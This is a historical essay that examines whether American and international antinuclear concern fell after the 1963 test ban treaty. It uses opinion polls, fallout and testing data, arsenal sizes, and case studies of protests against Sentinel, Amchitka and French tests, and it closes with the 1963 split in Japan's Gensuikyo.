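Boyer also cites figures from 1969, when 63 percent of Americans named Vietnam as a major problem and 2 percent named the danger of nuclear war. He took them from Richard Lemon's book *The Troubled American*, which reports a Gallup poll that asked for the "two or three most important problems". Allowing several answers raises the percentages. On its usual question, Gallup found that an average of 40 percent named Vietnam in 1969, so the 63 percent is not comparable with figures from earlier years. The 2 percent is more convincing evidence of low concern, because people could have named nuclear war second or third and almost nobody did. Some who feared that Vietnam would grow into a nuclear war may have answered "Vietnam".

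### The same questions before and after the treaty

Answers to the same question before and after the treaty give a better measure of the fall. Smith tracks Gallup's question about the most important problem, counting every answer about international affairs. These answers made up 72 percent of the total in November 1962, 28 percent in March 1964 and 20 percent in June 1964. The November figure was a crisis peak, but the June 1964 figure was also well below the summer 1962 low of 35 percent.

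By the time the Senate voted on the treaty, public concern had shifted from foreign affairs to race. In September 1963, after the March on Washington, 52 percent of Americans named race as the country's top problem, the highest figure Gallup has ever recorded for it, and only 3 percent still named Cuba. International problems again made up more than half of answers for much of 1965, as the United States sent more troops to Vietnam, but few Americans named nuclear war.

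Gallup also asked whether people thought another world war was likely within five years. Smith gives the share who said yes:

| Date | Expected world war within five years |
|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% |
| August 1959 | 19% |
| September 1961 | 53% |
| April 1963 | 24% |
| June 1965 | 34% |

The drop from 53 to 24 percent came before the treaty. By April 1963, four months before the signing, Americans were already much less afraid of war, and only 5 percent expected one within a year. Fear increased after the treaty, and in March 1966, 21 percent expected a world war within a year. The polling method had changed by then. In 1963, pollsters asked the one-year question only of people who had already said they expected war within five years. But Mueller compared paired questions like these with single ones and found little difference in the answers.

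Mueller also shows why changes in poll results matter more than the levels. In a 1976 poll, interviewers asked half the sample whether they expected the country to fight in a "war" within ten years, and 57 percent did. They asked the other half about a "world war", and 43 percent expected one. Mueller thought it meaningless to say how many people "actually believed" that war was coming, but reasonable to compare answers to the same question over time. Comparing answers this way, he found that expectations of war rose with hostile news and fell with conciliatory news.

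The treaty also did not make Americans much more hopeful about the Soviet Union. In June 1963, 48 percent thought a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible. The figure was 44 percent in mid-August, ten days after the signing, and 47 percent the following March. These differences are small enough to be chance. Journalists wrote about "euphoria" that fall, and the Joint Chiefs had feared it, but it does not appear in these answers. People may still have felt relief at the treaty without expecting a full settlement with Moscow. By December 1965, 82 percent of Americans expected a troubled year ahead.

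### Beliefs that hardly changed

Fiske, a psychologist, reviewed more than 50 studies of attitudes to nuclear war from 1945 to the mid-1980s and concluded that ordinary people's beliefs had changed "remarkably little". People interviewed in 1954 and in 1982 described a nuclear war in similar terms, mostly as ruined cities and total destruction. Throughout the period, between 63 and 79 percent thought that any new major war would be nuclear. Support for a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, which stood at about 77 percent, had also held firm since 1945.

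The one major change she found was growing pessimism. In the 1950s about 40 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by the early 1980s about 70 percent did.

Several of the main comparisons in Fiske's review are between surveys from the 1950s and the 1980s, and pollsters asked much less in between. Beliefs could have softened around 1970 and hardened again without the polls showing much of it. Her conclusion is also about averages, and one belief she did not discuss changed a good deal. In 1961, 49 percent of Americans expected Russia to be the greater threat to world peace in 1970, and 32 percent expected China to be. Russia then signed the test ban, which China refused to sign. By the end of 1964, after China had exploded its first bomb, 59 percent chose China and 20 percent Russia, according to Mueller.

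Well before 1963, people believed in the danger of war without thinking about it much. In July 1954, 59 percent of Americans told Gallup that there was much danger of a world war. *Not Many Worry About War*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that only 8 percent were "worried most" about war and other world problems in a poll of 6,500 people directed that summer by the Harvard sociologist Samuel Stouffer. In the spring of 1962, at the height of the campaign against testing, interviewers in two small Illinois communities asked what had been on people's minds in the past week. Just over a quarter had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, compared with 65 percent during the missile crisis.

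Fiske found that most people, even those who fear nuclear war, do not write to politicians, join groups, give money or sign petitions about it. Her evidence comes from the early 1980s, when a much larger movement was protesting in the streets. SANE had 25,000 people in 1958, or about one American in 7,000. A movement that small could collapse after 1963 without many Americans changing their minds about nuclear war, because most of those who feared it had never joined.

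### Peak and decline by country and measure

| Country | Measure | High point | Later reading | How far they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Student Peace Union convention (Boyer) | Hundreds of delegates, early 1960s | 25 delegates, spring 1964 | Well, though the later number may rest on memory |
| United States | SANE membership (Paradowski) | About 25,000 in 1958 | Falling faster after 1963 | Poorly, with no count for the 1960s after the treaty |
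| United States | Women Strike for Peace turnout | 50,000 in November 1961, by the organizers' estimate | None | Not at all, because the group kept no list |
| United States | Magazine articles on nuclear weapons (Boyer) | Surge from 1954 | Steep fall after 1963 | Direction only |
| United States | War named as a top fear or problem (Boyer) | 64% in 1959 | 16% in 1965 | Poorly, since the questions probably differed |
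| United States | International affairs as the top problem (Smith) | 72% in November 1962 | 20% in June 1964 | Well, but it covers all foreign affairs |
| United States | Nuclear war among two or three top problems (Boyer) | None | 2% in 1969 | No earlier poll with the same wording |
| United States | World war expected within five years (Smith) | 53% in September 1961 | 24% in April 1963, 34% in June 1965 | Well, and the fall came before the treaty |
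| Britain | Aldermaston march (Wittner) | Up to 150,000 | Insignificant by the mid-1960s, according to Young | Direction only |
| 13 countries, later 20 | Easter marches (*The Nuclear Threat Ignored*) | 500,000 in 1964, up from 200,000 in 1962 | Almost no protest by the late 1960s | Direction only after 1964 |

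## Did the nuclear danger fall too?

Public concern fell within months of the 1963 treaty. That was reasonable if the danger had also fallen, but the danger had three parts: fallout from tests, the weapons themselves, and the chance that a government would use them. By 1980 fallout had dropped to a small fraction of its peak, but there were more weapons and they were more capable. The chance of war probably fell for much of the period, though nobody could measure it and historians still disagree about why it fell.

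### Fallout after 1963

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR (2000), estimated in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* that the average person's yearly dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and was below 0.006 by the 1990s. (The millisievert is a unit for the harm a dose of radiation is likely to do to the body.) An older and rougher calculation by the same committee put the peak at 0.14 and found that the dose had dropped almost tenfold by 1979.

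People near the test sites received far higher doses than these averages. About 180,000 people in communities around the Nevada site received an average of 2.8 millisieverts from the tests there. On Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, 67 people received an average of about 1,900 millisieverts from the Bravo test alone.

The radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963, although the heaviest testing came in 1961 and 1962, because large explosions throw much of their debris into the stratosphere, and it takes more than a year on average to come down. Fallout would have declined once the tests stopped, with or without a treaty. The treaty kept the three governments from starting again, as they had in 1961 when the voluntary halt broke down.

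Researchers in St. Louis and Europe found that strontium-90 in baby teeth also fell sharply, but the strontium already on the ground lasted much longer. The total there peaked only between 1967 and 1972, and about half of it would still be there in 2000. Fresh debris contaminates food directly in the year it lands. After that, strontium enters food more slowly, through plant roots. Children's exposure could therefore drop while the soil was still heavily contaminated.

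UNSCEAR also found that cesium-137, which passes into the diet faster than strontium, was the largest source of radiation in food while open-air testing was at its height. Strontium overtook it only in 1967, because strontium stays longer in the body and kept moving from the soil into crops. The campaigners had good reason to worry about strontium, since it lodges in children's bones, but it was only part of the hazard they were protesting.

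### The tests that France and China continued

France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. China carried out 22 such tests between 1964 and 1980. From 1968, these tests produced most of the new strontium-90 that fell on the northern hemisphere, though the amounts were far below those of the early 1960s. France exploded most of its bombs from balloons over two uninhabited atolls in the South Pacific. The debris usually blew east over empty ocean, but after a test in July 1974 rain brought some of it down on Tahiti. UNSCEAR estimated that the five worst French tests gave the most exposed people doses of 1 to 5 millisieverts in the following year.

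France held its last atmospheric tests in 1974. The National Security Archive (2013), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the pressure on France from Greenpeace voyages, a ruling of the International Court of Justice, and protests by governments around the Pacific. Opposition to testing had therefore survived in some places during the movement's quiet years, and it was strongest where people still lived downwind.

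The American government did little to help. The Nixon administration, which wanted better relations with France, stopped criticizing its tests in 1969. The Pentagon also used the French tests to collect data on weapons effects that it could no longer legally produce itself. In 1973 it proposed flying helicopters near the test site to send radar signals through the mushroom cloud. State Department officials warned that such close monitoring might count as taking part in an atmospheric test, which the treaty forbade, but their superiors overruled them.

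China's last atmospheric test, in October 1980, had a yield of 200 kilotons, and American officials said it created health risks for air travelers and others in the Pacific. Chinese diplomats found such complaints hypocritical. When Washington brought up the fallout from a 1976 test, one replied that the United States had "no credentials to raise this question".

Békés (2018), in *The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, calls the 1963 ban the key treaty that solved the "global environmental crisis of nuclear pollution". That is close to right for fallout over most of the world, but atmospheric tests continued for another 17 years, until two governments outside the treaty decided to stop them.

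### Leaks from underground tests

Underground tests sometimes vented radioactive material. UNSCEAR cites a count of 32 underground tests in Nevada that contaminated land outside the site, out of more than 800 American underground tests. The worst American case was Baneberry, on December 18, 1970. The ground opened, a cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and radiation reached a camp where hundreds of workers were stationed. Canada detected radioactive particles on its side of the border. The United States stopped underground testing for six months and spent heavily on better ways to seal the shafts.

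Soviet tests leaked more often, and some were much larger. One on October 27, 1966, had a yield of about 1.2 megatons. In December 1971 an American official told a British diplomat that Soviet tests had leaked six times in the past year.

The negotiators had never discussed how to interpret the treaty's ban on debris crossing borders. Washington took it to cover both gases and particles, while Moscow thought it covered only particles. When American aircraft and ground stations picked up debris from a Soviet test in January 1965, Secretary of State Dean Rusk protested and the Soviet ambassador denied that anything had crossed the border. Within the American government, Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission did not think the test had violated the treaty, but officials at the CIA and the State Department did.

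At first newspapers reported these disputes. In early 1967 the Soviet ambassador asked the Americans to stop raising the incidents, because opponents could use them to undermine the treaty. The two governments kept exchanging complaints, but in private. One American official called this the "existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". He explained that it served both countries, and that the United States also wanted the Soviets to contain their tests better to limit opposition to all nuclear testing. The National Security Archive found that press coverage of the American complaints stopped after October 1967, and the U.S. government did not acknowledge them until 1986.

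The leaks were a minor hazard compared with open-air testing, and for most people they would not have justified the alarm of 1962. But news of this kind had brought parents into the movement in the 1950s, and officials of both governments had agreed, at least tacitly, to keep the leaks out of the papers.

### Counting American tests

Boyer argues that the weapons side of the danger grew after the treaty, and one of his main pieces of evidence is that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The official record is the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), which has these yearly totals, leaving out 28 tests held jointly with Britain:

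| Year | Tests | Year | Tests | Year | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 1965 | 38 | 1973 | 24 |
| 1958 | 77 | 1966 | 48 | 1974 | 22 |
| 1959 | 0 | 1967 | 42 | 1975 | 22 |
| 1960 | 0 | 1968 | 56 | 1976 | 20 |
| 1961 | 10 | 1969 | 46 | 1977 | 20 |
| 1962 | 96 | 1970 | 39 | 1978 | 19 |
| 1963 | 43 | 1971 | 24 | 1979 | 15 |
| 1964 | 45 | 1972 | 27 | 1980 | 14 |

The United States carried out 183 tests from 1958 to 1962 and 229 from 1964 to 1968, so Boyer is correct. But his earlier period includes the moratorium, when the country tested nothing for almost three years. It also includes the rush before the moratorium began and the burst of testing after it ended, and these two years account for 173 of the 183 tests. Other choices of years give quite different answers:

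| Years before the treaty | Tests | Years after | Tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–62 (Boyer's comparison) | 183 | 1964–68 | 229 | Up 25% |
| 1954–58, ending with the moratorium | 151 | 1964–68 | 229 | Up 52% |
| 1956–58 and 1961–62, the last five years with tests | 233 | 1964–68 | 229 | Down 2% |
| 1953–62 | 268 | 1964–73 | 389 | Up 45% |

Between 1958 and 1962 the United States was testing for only about 25 months, and it averaged seven tests a month during those months. From 1964 to 1968 it averaged fewer than four a month.

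The pace of testing in 1962 was probably exceptional, as it had been in 1958, because both peaks came from governments hurrying to test before a ban or to catch up after one. On that reading, American testing continued after the treaty at about its old rate or faster. The treaty was followed by a large drop only if the 1962 pace would otherwise have become normal. About two-thirds of all American tests took place after 1963, and the treaty clearly did not slow the American program in its first five years.

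American testing later declined, from 56 tests in 1968 to 14 in 1980, even though the public was paying little attention. Soviet testing rose from about ten tests in 1964 to about thirty a year in the late 1970s.

The yearly totals also leave out some explosions, because engineers sometimes set off several nuclear charges at once in an underground test, usually two to four and in one case eight. This saved money, and UNSCEAR notes that it made the tests harder to measure from a distance.

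### Where the tests took place and how large they were

Since June 1963 all American tests have been underground, most of them in Nevada and a few in Colorado, New Mexico, Mississippi and Alaska. The United States held its last Pacific test in November 1962, so the shift underground had begun before the treaty. The Soviet Union had two main test sites. It carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, about 340 of them underground, and set off its largest explosions on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

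The five-year comparison cannot be repeated exactly for explosive yield, because the Department of Energy published many yields only as ranges, such as 20 to 200 kilotons, but total yield clearly fell. UNSCEAR puts the combined yield of all countries' atmospheric tests at 440 megatons and that of all underground tests, over four decades, at 90 megatons. The whole Soviet underground program came to 38 megatons, less than the single bomb of October 1961. Three of the four heaviest years of atmospheric testing (1958, 1961 and 1962) fall inside Boyer's earlier period. The largest American underground test, in Alaska in 1971, was under 5 megatons, a third of the size of Bravo.

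Boyer mentions that some underground tests were fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That would be about 750 kilotons, well below the yield of the tests that had caused the fallout scare.

Testing fell steeply after 1963 when measured by explosive force. Explosive force is the right measure for fallout, but a poor one for progress in weapons design. Designers can learn what they need for a smaller or lighter warhead from a small explosion, and by the late 1960s both governments wanted smaller warheads.

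### Warheads and missiles

The American stockpile, already very large in 1963, peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and shrank to about 24,000 by 1980, mainly because the armed forces retired older short-range weapons. The Soviet Union never published its totals, but by the usual estimates it had about 3,000 warheads in 1962 and about 30,000 in 1980. The two countries' combined total rose from roughly 30,000 to more than 50,000 over the same period. Wittner, in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, puts the world's peak, which came in the mid-1980s, at 70,000.

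The fall in the American total is misleading because the number of long-range warheads, which could reach the Soviet Union, rose. The main reason was the MIRV, or "multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle", which let one missile carry several warheads instead of one and send each to a different target. Boyer writes that one missile could carry up to sixteen. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. Designers had to make the warheads small enough to fit, and they did so while the treaty allowed only underground tests.

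MIRVs made arms control harder. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, which included a five-year limit on missile launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles. Either side could put more warheads on each missile and stay within the limit.

Strategists also feared that MIRVs made a first strike more tempting. If both sides have 100 missiles with one warhead each, the side that attacks first uses up one missile for every enemy missile it destroys, and gains nothing. If each missile carries ten accurate warheads, ten missiles might destroy all 100 on the other side. In a crisis, each government would then have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles. Submarines reduced that danger because they are hard to find and would survive to retaliate.

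The damage a war could do to Americans grew most in these years. In 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, along with some bombers. By 1980 it had more than a thousand such missiles. Boyer is therefore right that the danger from weapons increased, although the number of tests is not his best evidence.

### The chance of war

The number of warheads is a poor measure of the risk that someone will use them. Boyer argues that Americans had little objective reason to relax, but he adds that the thaw after 1963 gave the decline in fear "a certain rational basis", because a nuclear war seemed less likely even as the arsenals grew.

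The best evidence that the risk fell is that nothing as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis happened in the years that followed. Both governments took steps to avoid a repeat. During the crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which opened at the end of August. They used it during the 1967 Middle East war to avoid misreading each other's naval movements. By the early 1970s the easing of relations known as détente had brought summit meetings, trade and the SALT agreements.

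But new risks also appeared. When China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the wider nuclear weapons spread, the greater the chance that someone would use them and start a war that could escalate. It called the treaty a step in the right direction, but "only a first step". In October 1973, during another Middle East war, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert because it feared Soviet troops would intervene. In November 1979, a training program appeared on American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and officers took several minutes to establish that it was false.

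The best-known attempt to sum up such judgments is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. The closer the hands are to midnight, the closer its editors think the world is to catastrophe. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight at the start of 1963, as Murfin (2017) recounts. Its later settings were:

| Year | Minutes to midnight | Main reason |
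|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 12 | The test ban treaty |
| 1968 | 7 | French and Chinese weapons, and wars in Asia and the Middle East |
| 1969 | 10 | The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons |
| 1972 | 12 | The SALT agreements |
| 1974 | 9 | India's first nuclear test and slow progress in SALT |
| 1980 | 7 | Failing arms talks and new conflicts |

By this measure, the danger fell in 1963, rose again within five years, and was back where it started by 1980. The Clock doesn't reflect the most dangerous moment of the period, the Cuban missile crisis, because it ended before the editors could respond. The Clock is also poor evidence on whether treaties reduce the danger, because an arms control agreement was the editors' main reason all three times they moved the hands back in these years. Rabinowitch complained of Americans' fading interest only a few months after his own magazine had moved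 the Clock to its most reassuring setting so far.

The chance of war is contested, partly because historians cannot count the wars that nearly broke out and partly because people disagree about the effect of larger arsenals. Many strategists believed that once each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, neither would dare to start a war, so the growth of the Soviet arsenal made war less likely. Critics replied that this depends on leaders staying calm and machines working correctly, and the false alarm of 1979 supports them. Both could be right, since if the yearly chance of war halved while the number of people it would kill doubled, the expected number of deaths would stay the same.

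The other disagreement is about what reduced Cold War hostility. Wittner credits the treaty and the campaign behind it, and says they opened the way to détente. But the share of Americans who expected a world war had fallen sharply before the treaty. Fear from the Cuban missile crisis may have led to both the treaty and the calmer relations that followed. The treaty could still have helped by showing each government that the other would keep an agreement, but it is hard to separate its effect from that of the crisis.

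### Feld, Myrdal and Wittner

Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most quoted verdict in 1975. He wrote that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster". Radiation measurements support the first judgment, which is about fallout. The second, about weapons development, is harder to assess because it depends on what the treaty is compared with. The treaty was hardly a disaster compared with no agreement, since the same governments could then have gone on testing both underground and in the open air. It was a serious failure if the alternative was a full test ban, but that assumes a full ban was achievable. Feld said nothing in these phrases about whether war had become less likely.

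Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament specialist, is sometimes quoted alongside him, but the passage Boyer cites is about SALT. In 1976 she wrote that the talks had "institutionalized" the arms competition and that "by no stretch of the imagination" were they arms limitation. She was writing about the weapons themselves, and the growth in warheads under the launcher limits supports her view. In 1972 a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had made a similar complaint, pointing out that despite the treaties, governments had given up no weapons system except to replace it with a newer one.

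These judgments date from the 1970s, when the arsenals were still growing. Wittner, writing in 2023 with knowledge of what came later, judges the treaty much more favorably. He concedes that it did little to stop the arms race, because the governments moved their tests underground. But he calls it a turning point in world history, mainly because it eased relations between the superpowers and proved that nuclear agreements were possible. He adds that nuclear weapons spread less widely than people expected, and that the number of warheads has fallen from 70,000 to about 12,500.

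Most of Wittner's praise therefore concerns the chance of war and the treaties that came afterward. The number of warheads did fall, but the drop began more than twenty years after the 1963 treaty, and after mass protest had returned, so it is little evidence of whether Americans in 1970 were right to worry less. They had good reason to stop worrying about fallout in milk and some reason to think war less likely than in 1962, but no reason to think that the weapons were under control.

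## How could the treaty itself have weakened the movement?

Antinuclear activism in the United States shrank so soon after the treaty that many people have blamed the treaty. It could have weakened the movement in four ways. People may have decided that the danger was now smaller, or stopped noticing it once the tests moved underground. Campaigners may have lost the one demand that united them, and the treaty may have set allies against each other. Because these explanations lead to different predictions, later protests help to test them, especially protests in places where nuclear weapons still threatened people close to home.

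### A smaller danger

Boyer lists "the perception of diminished risk" first among his causes. On this account, when governments sign an agreement and newspapers present it as progress, people turn to other concerns because they believe their leaders have started to control the danger. The coverage in 1963 encouraged that belief. A New York Times banner headline called the agreement a "Major Step toward Easing Tension". Even I. F. Stone, later one of the treaty's harshest critics, wrote that September that "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again".

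Fear of war did not drop among the public as a whole after the signing, although it should have if relief of this kind emptied the movement. The share of Americans who expected a world war within five years had already fallen by more than half before the treaty, and it was higher in mid-1965 than in the spring of 1963.

The evidence about activists is stronger. In 1963 Students for a Democratic Society, soon to be the main organization of the student left, issued a manifesto, *America and the New Era*, that cited the treaty as a sign of the Kennedy administration's "deep desire to avoid general nuclear war". The students concluded that they could trust officials to prevent one and should themselves work on poverty at home and American intervention abroad. Several of the group's leaders had come from the campaign against testing. Wittner, in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, describes a similar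 mood among older campaigners. He thinks the movement faded after 1963 largely because it had succeeded, with the treaty in force, relations with Moscow improving, and many activists feeling that they "could return to their private concerns".

Wittner does not say how many activists felt this way, and the students had other reasons to change course. But the polls and these accounts can both be accurate, because the movement was small enough to lose most of its members without a visible change in national polls.

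### Out of sight

Boyer's next cause is "the loss of immediacy". Before 1963, newspapers could print pictures of the mushroom cloud from an open-air test and, some weeks later, report radiation readings from rain and milk. An underground test usually produced only a tremor on a seismograph, so editors ran fewer stories. Novelists and filmmakers also moved to other subjects. People came across the subject less often and thought about it less, which gave editors even less reason to cover it. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that nuclear missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled, and so we scarcely think of them".

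The treaty was only partly responsible for the movement's decline. The government also played down civil defense after the early 1960s, which removed the air-raid drills and shelter plans that had kept nuclear war in people's minds.

One small experiment suggests that vivid depictions of nuclear war can increase opposition to it. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tests immediately afterward showed more resistance to the idea of nuclear war. Boyer doubts that the effect lasted. He compares the students to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and speed up again as the memory fades.

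If protest depends on harm that people can see or easily imagine, it should have continued after 1963 wherever such harm remained and faded when the harm moved away. Three campaigns of the late 1960s and early 1970s allow a rough test of this idea.

### Nuclear missiles in the suburbs

In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles that would shoot down incoming warheads. It was meant mainly to stop an attack by China, which did not yet have missiles that could reach the United States. Two months later the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for bases, and eight were near major cities. *Stopping Sentinel* (2019), an online copy of a chapter from the 1970s, describes what happened next.

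Near Chicago, the opposition began with physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center. Some of them had met over lunch for several years to discuss the arms race. In October 1968 one of them, John Erskine, read in his local paper that the Army might put missiles in a nearby suburb. The group studied the subject for two weeks and then went to the press. On November 15 Chicago newspapers carried two-inch headlines about "A-Missile Sites in Western Suburbs", and people called Erskine all evening to ask how they could help.

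One possible site was the town dump in Westchester. Nearly 400 people came to a meeting there, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the missiles. "We'd rather have the dump," said a woman who was collecting signatures. The Army then chose Libertyville, a more conservative town whose mayor was willing to trust the military. It sent a general and the Pentagon's head of research to reassure the residents. The Argonne physicists in the audience handed out leaflets mapping the sixty square miles that one warhead would flatten and burn if it went off by accident. The general said such an accident could not happen. The physicists answered that these warheads had to be ready to fire at a moment's notice, and that "a hair trigger cannot simultaneously be a stiff trigger". Several village boards in the area voted against the base.

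In Seattle, the Army wanted to build on land the city had planned to make a park. The coalition against it included both the Audubon Society, a conservation group, and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. In Reading, Massachusetts, more than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing early in 1969. One of the critics on the panel was Jerome Wiesner, who had seen "little public concern" about antimissile weapons less than two years earlier. Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois told a congressional hearing, recorded in *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System*, that "significant protest" had also sprung up in Detroit and Los Angeles. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all opposing the system.

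Most of the scientists thought an uncontrolled arms race was much more dangerous than an accident in the suburbs, which they admitted was unlikely. They stressed the accident because it got public attention, and some found this discouraging. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, people had been largely silent while both sides built enough weapons to destroy civilization, and became active only when weapons were about to be placed near their homes.

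On March 14, 1969, President Nixon announced that the bases would move away from the cities. He renamed the system Safeguard and made protecting American missile silos its main purpose. The furor continued after the change of name before it began to fade, according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*, which describes marchers shouting "No bombs in the backyard!" In Fargo, North Dakota, several hundred people came to hear one of the Argonne physicists attack Safeguard. In May 1970 activists planned a large demonstration at Nekoma, a town of 87 people next to one of the new sites.

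By then, however, the main fight was in the Senate, where experts now argued about whether the radars would survive an attack and whether an enemy could get past the defenses cheaply. In August 1969 the Senate let the first two bases go ahead after the vice president broke a tie. Over the next two years the Senate Armed Services Committee turned down much of the rest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build no more than two antimissile sites each. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said he accepted the limit because he had concluded Congress would never pay for the full system.

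The suburban protests fit the idea that people act on harm close to home, since they began when the Army chose sites and weakened after it abandoned them. They also had the lasting effect of making missile defense a national issue that Congress expected to decide for itself.

### Amchitka

Moving a nuclear test underground was not always enough to make it easy to ignore. The United States carried out three underground tests between 1965 and 1971 on Amchitka, a remote island in Alaska's Aleutian chain. People on the Pacific coast remembered the 1964 Alaska earthquake, which had sent a deadly wave as far as California, and many feared that a large explosion in an earthquake zone would set off another. Just before the October 1969 test, thousands of protesters, many of them students, blocked the border between British Columbia and the United States.

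Some Vancouver activists then formed the Don't Make a Wave Committee, named for the tidal wave they feared a test could cause. In September 1971 they sent a chartered fishing boat, renamed Greenpeace for the voyage, toward Amchitka to disrupt the next test, but it never reached the island. Opponents also sued, and on November 6 the Supreme Court voted four to three not to stop the test. The bomb, the largest the United States ever tested underground, went off the same day and caused no tidal wave. A few months later the Atomic Energy Commission gave up the site.

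The border protest ended when the United States stopped testing at Amchitka, although it went on testing in Nevada. The organizers named their group Greenpeace and began protesting against France, which was still testing in the atmosphere.

### The French tests

In 1972 David McTaggart, a Canadian working with Greenpeace, sailed a small yacht into the French test zone around Moruroa Atoll, where a French warship collided with it. When he returned the next year, French sailors boarded the yacht and beat him. New Zealand's government sent two frigates to the zone, one after the other, the first with a cabinet minister aboard. Trade unions in Australia and New Zealand refused to handle French ships and cargo, and both governments sued France at the International Court of Justice. They objected mainly to fallout on their own people. At the end of 1974 the court dropped the case because France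 had promised to stop testing in the air.

France moved its tests underground in 1975 but held them at the same atolls. The Australian and New Zealand governments then did much less to oppose them, though the change in testing may not be the only reason, since both countries elected conservative governments late that year. Smaller groups went on protesting. In April 1975 activists from around the Pacific met in Fiji to launch a campaign for a nuclear-free region. Ten years later French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbor, where it was preparing to sail for Moruroa, one of the test atolls. A photographer was killed.

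The largest protests against French testing came in 1995, twenty years after France moved its tests underground. When President Jacques Chirac ended a three-year pause in testing, people in many countries demonstrated and stopped buying French wine, and rioters in Tahiti set fire to the airport. Most of the protesters had no more reason to fear fallout than before the pause, so a government's decision to resume testing can draw public attention to a danger people can't see.

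In all three campaigns, protest weakened once the nearby harm ended or people stopped expecting it. This is good evidence that the test ban movement lost much of its support because testing moved underground. News reports also seem to matter as much as physical harm. People worried about underground tests when they had a reason to imagine the effects or when a government did something sudden, and American newspapers gave them few such reasons after 1963.

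### No simple demand left

A movement grows more easily when people who want different things can ask for the same thing. The sociologist David Meyer makes this point in his essay *How to Save the World*, writing that movements build around simple demands, "those that might fit on a placard or poster". Movements decline when governments make those demands seem less urgent, because a broad coalition then becomes harder to hold together.

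"Stop the tests" had been a focal demand that parents worried about fallout in milk could share with pacifists who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. After 1963 each of the remaining demands was harder to explain or to win. To argue for a full test ban, activists had to take a position on inspections and on whether underground tests could be told apart from earthquakes. A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would mainly restrict countries that had none, and disarmament had no obvious first step.

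If this account is right, activists would have spread out over several causes after 1963, and crowds would have returned when somebody found another simple demand. Some evidence supports both. By 1966 SANE's board was treating disarmament, testing and the spread of weapons as a single agenda item. The demand "No bombs in the backyard" drew crowds, which thinned once the debate turned to radars.

This explanation has two problems, however. First, a call to stop all tests would still have been a simple demand in 1964, but the health risk that made parents care about testing had disappeared. This makes it hard to separate the effect of losing the demand from the effect of losing the visible harm. Second, CND's main aim was for Britain to give up its own nuclear weapons, which the treaty did nothing to achieve. CND kept its demand and still faded within a few years.

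### The split in Japan

The treaty could also have divided the movement. After a partial agreement, every group in a coalition has to say whether it counts as progress. Groups that had wanted the same thing for different reasons may disagree and then refuse to work together.

The clearest example is the split in Gensuikyo, the Japan Council against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs. Gensuikyo had grown out of the petitions that followed the Lucky Dragon affair. On August 5, 1963, the day ministers signed the treaty in Moscow, it opened its ninth world conference in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park and broke in two. Okahata (1995), in the newspaper series *History of Hiroshima*, reconstructs the quarrel from interviews with people who were there.

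The final argument was over the treaty. The Socialist Party and the Sohyo trade union federation welcomed it as a result of the movement's own work. The Communist Party, taking a position close to China's, said a ban that omitted underground tests was an illusion. Makoto Kitanishi, deputy head of the Hiroshima chapter, recalled in *My Life*, an interview with Hiroshima's main newspaper, Chugoku Shimbun, that some union officials wanted to make praise for the treaty one of the movement's principles. His chapter tried to write a speech that both sides could accept. It called for opposition to "any kind of nuclear test of any nation", a phrase Kitanishi found labored, and included a few words in favor of the treaty.

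The compromise failed when the Socialists and the unions, fearing that the Communists would control the conference, walked out just before it opened. The union members in charge of security left with them, and students occupied the space in front of the memorial to the dead until the police carried them away. Some of the remaining audience booed when Ichiro Moritaki, the head of the Hiroshima chapter, gave the speech. The next day 7,000 supporters of the Socialists and the unions held their own rally, which led to a rival organization, the Japan Congress against A- and H-Bombs. Okahata writes that many citizens and survivors of the bombing distanced themselves from both organizations, and that the movement then stagnated for many years.

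The sides had formed before the test ban treaty, although the timing makes the treaty look like the cause of the split. Conservatives had left the council around 1960 because it opposed Japan's revised security treaty with the United States. Members of a moderate socialist party followed. Okahata calls them Socialists, but another article in the Chugoku Shimbun identifies them as Democratic Socialists. This is more plausible because the Socialist Party was still in the council in 1963.

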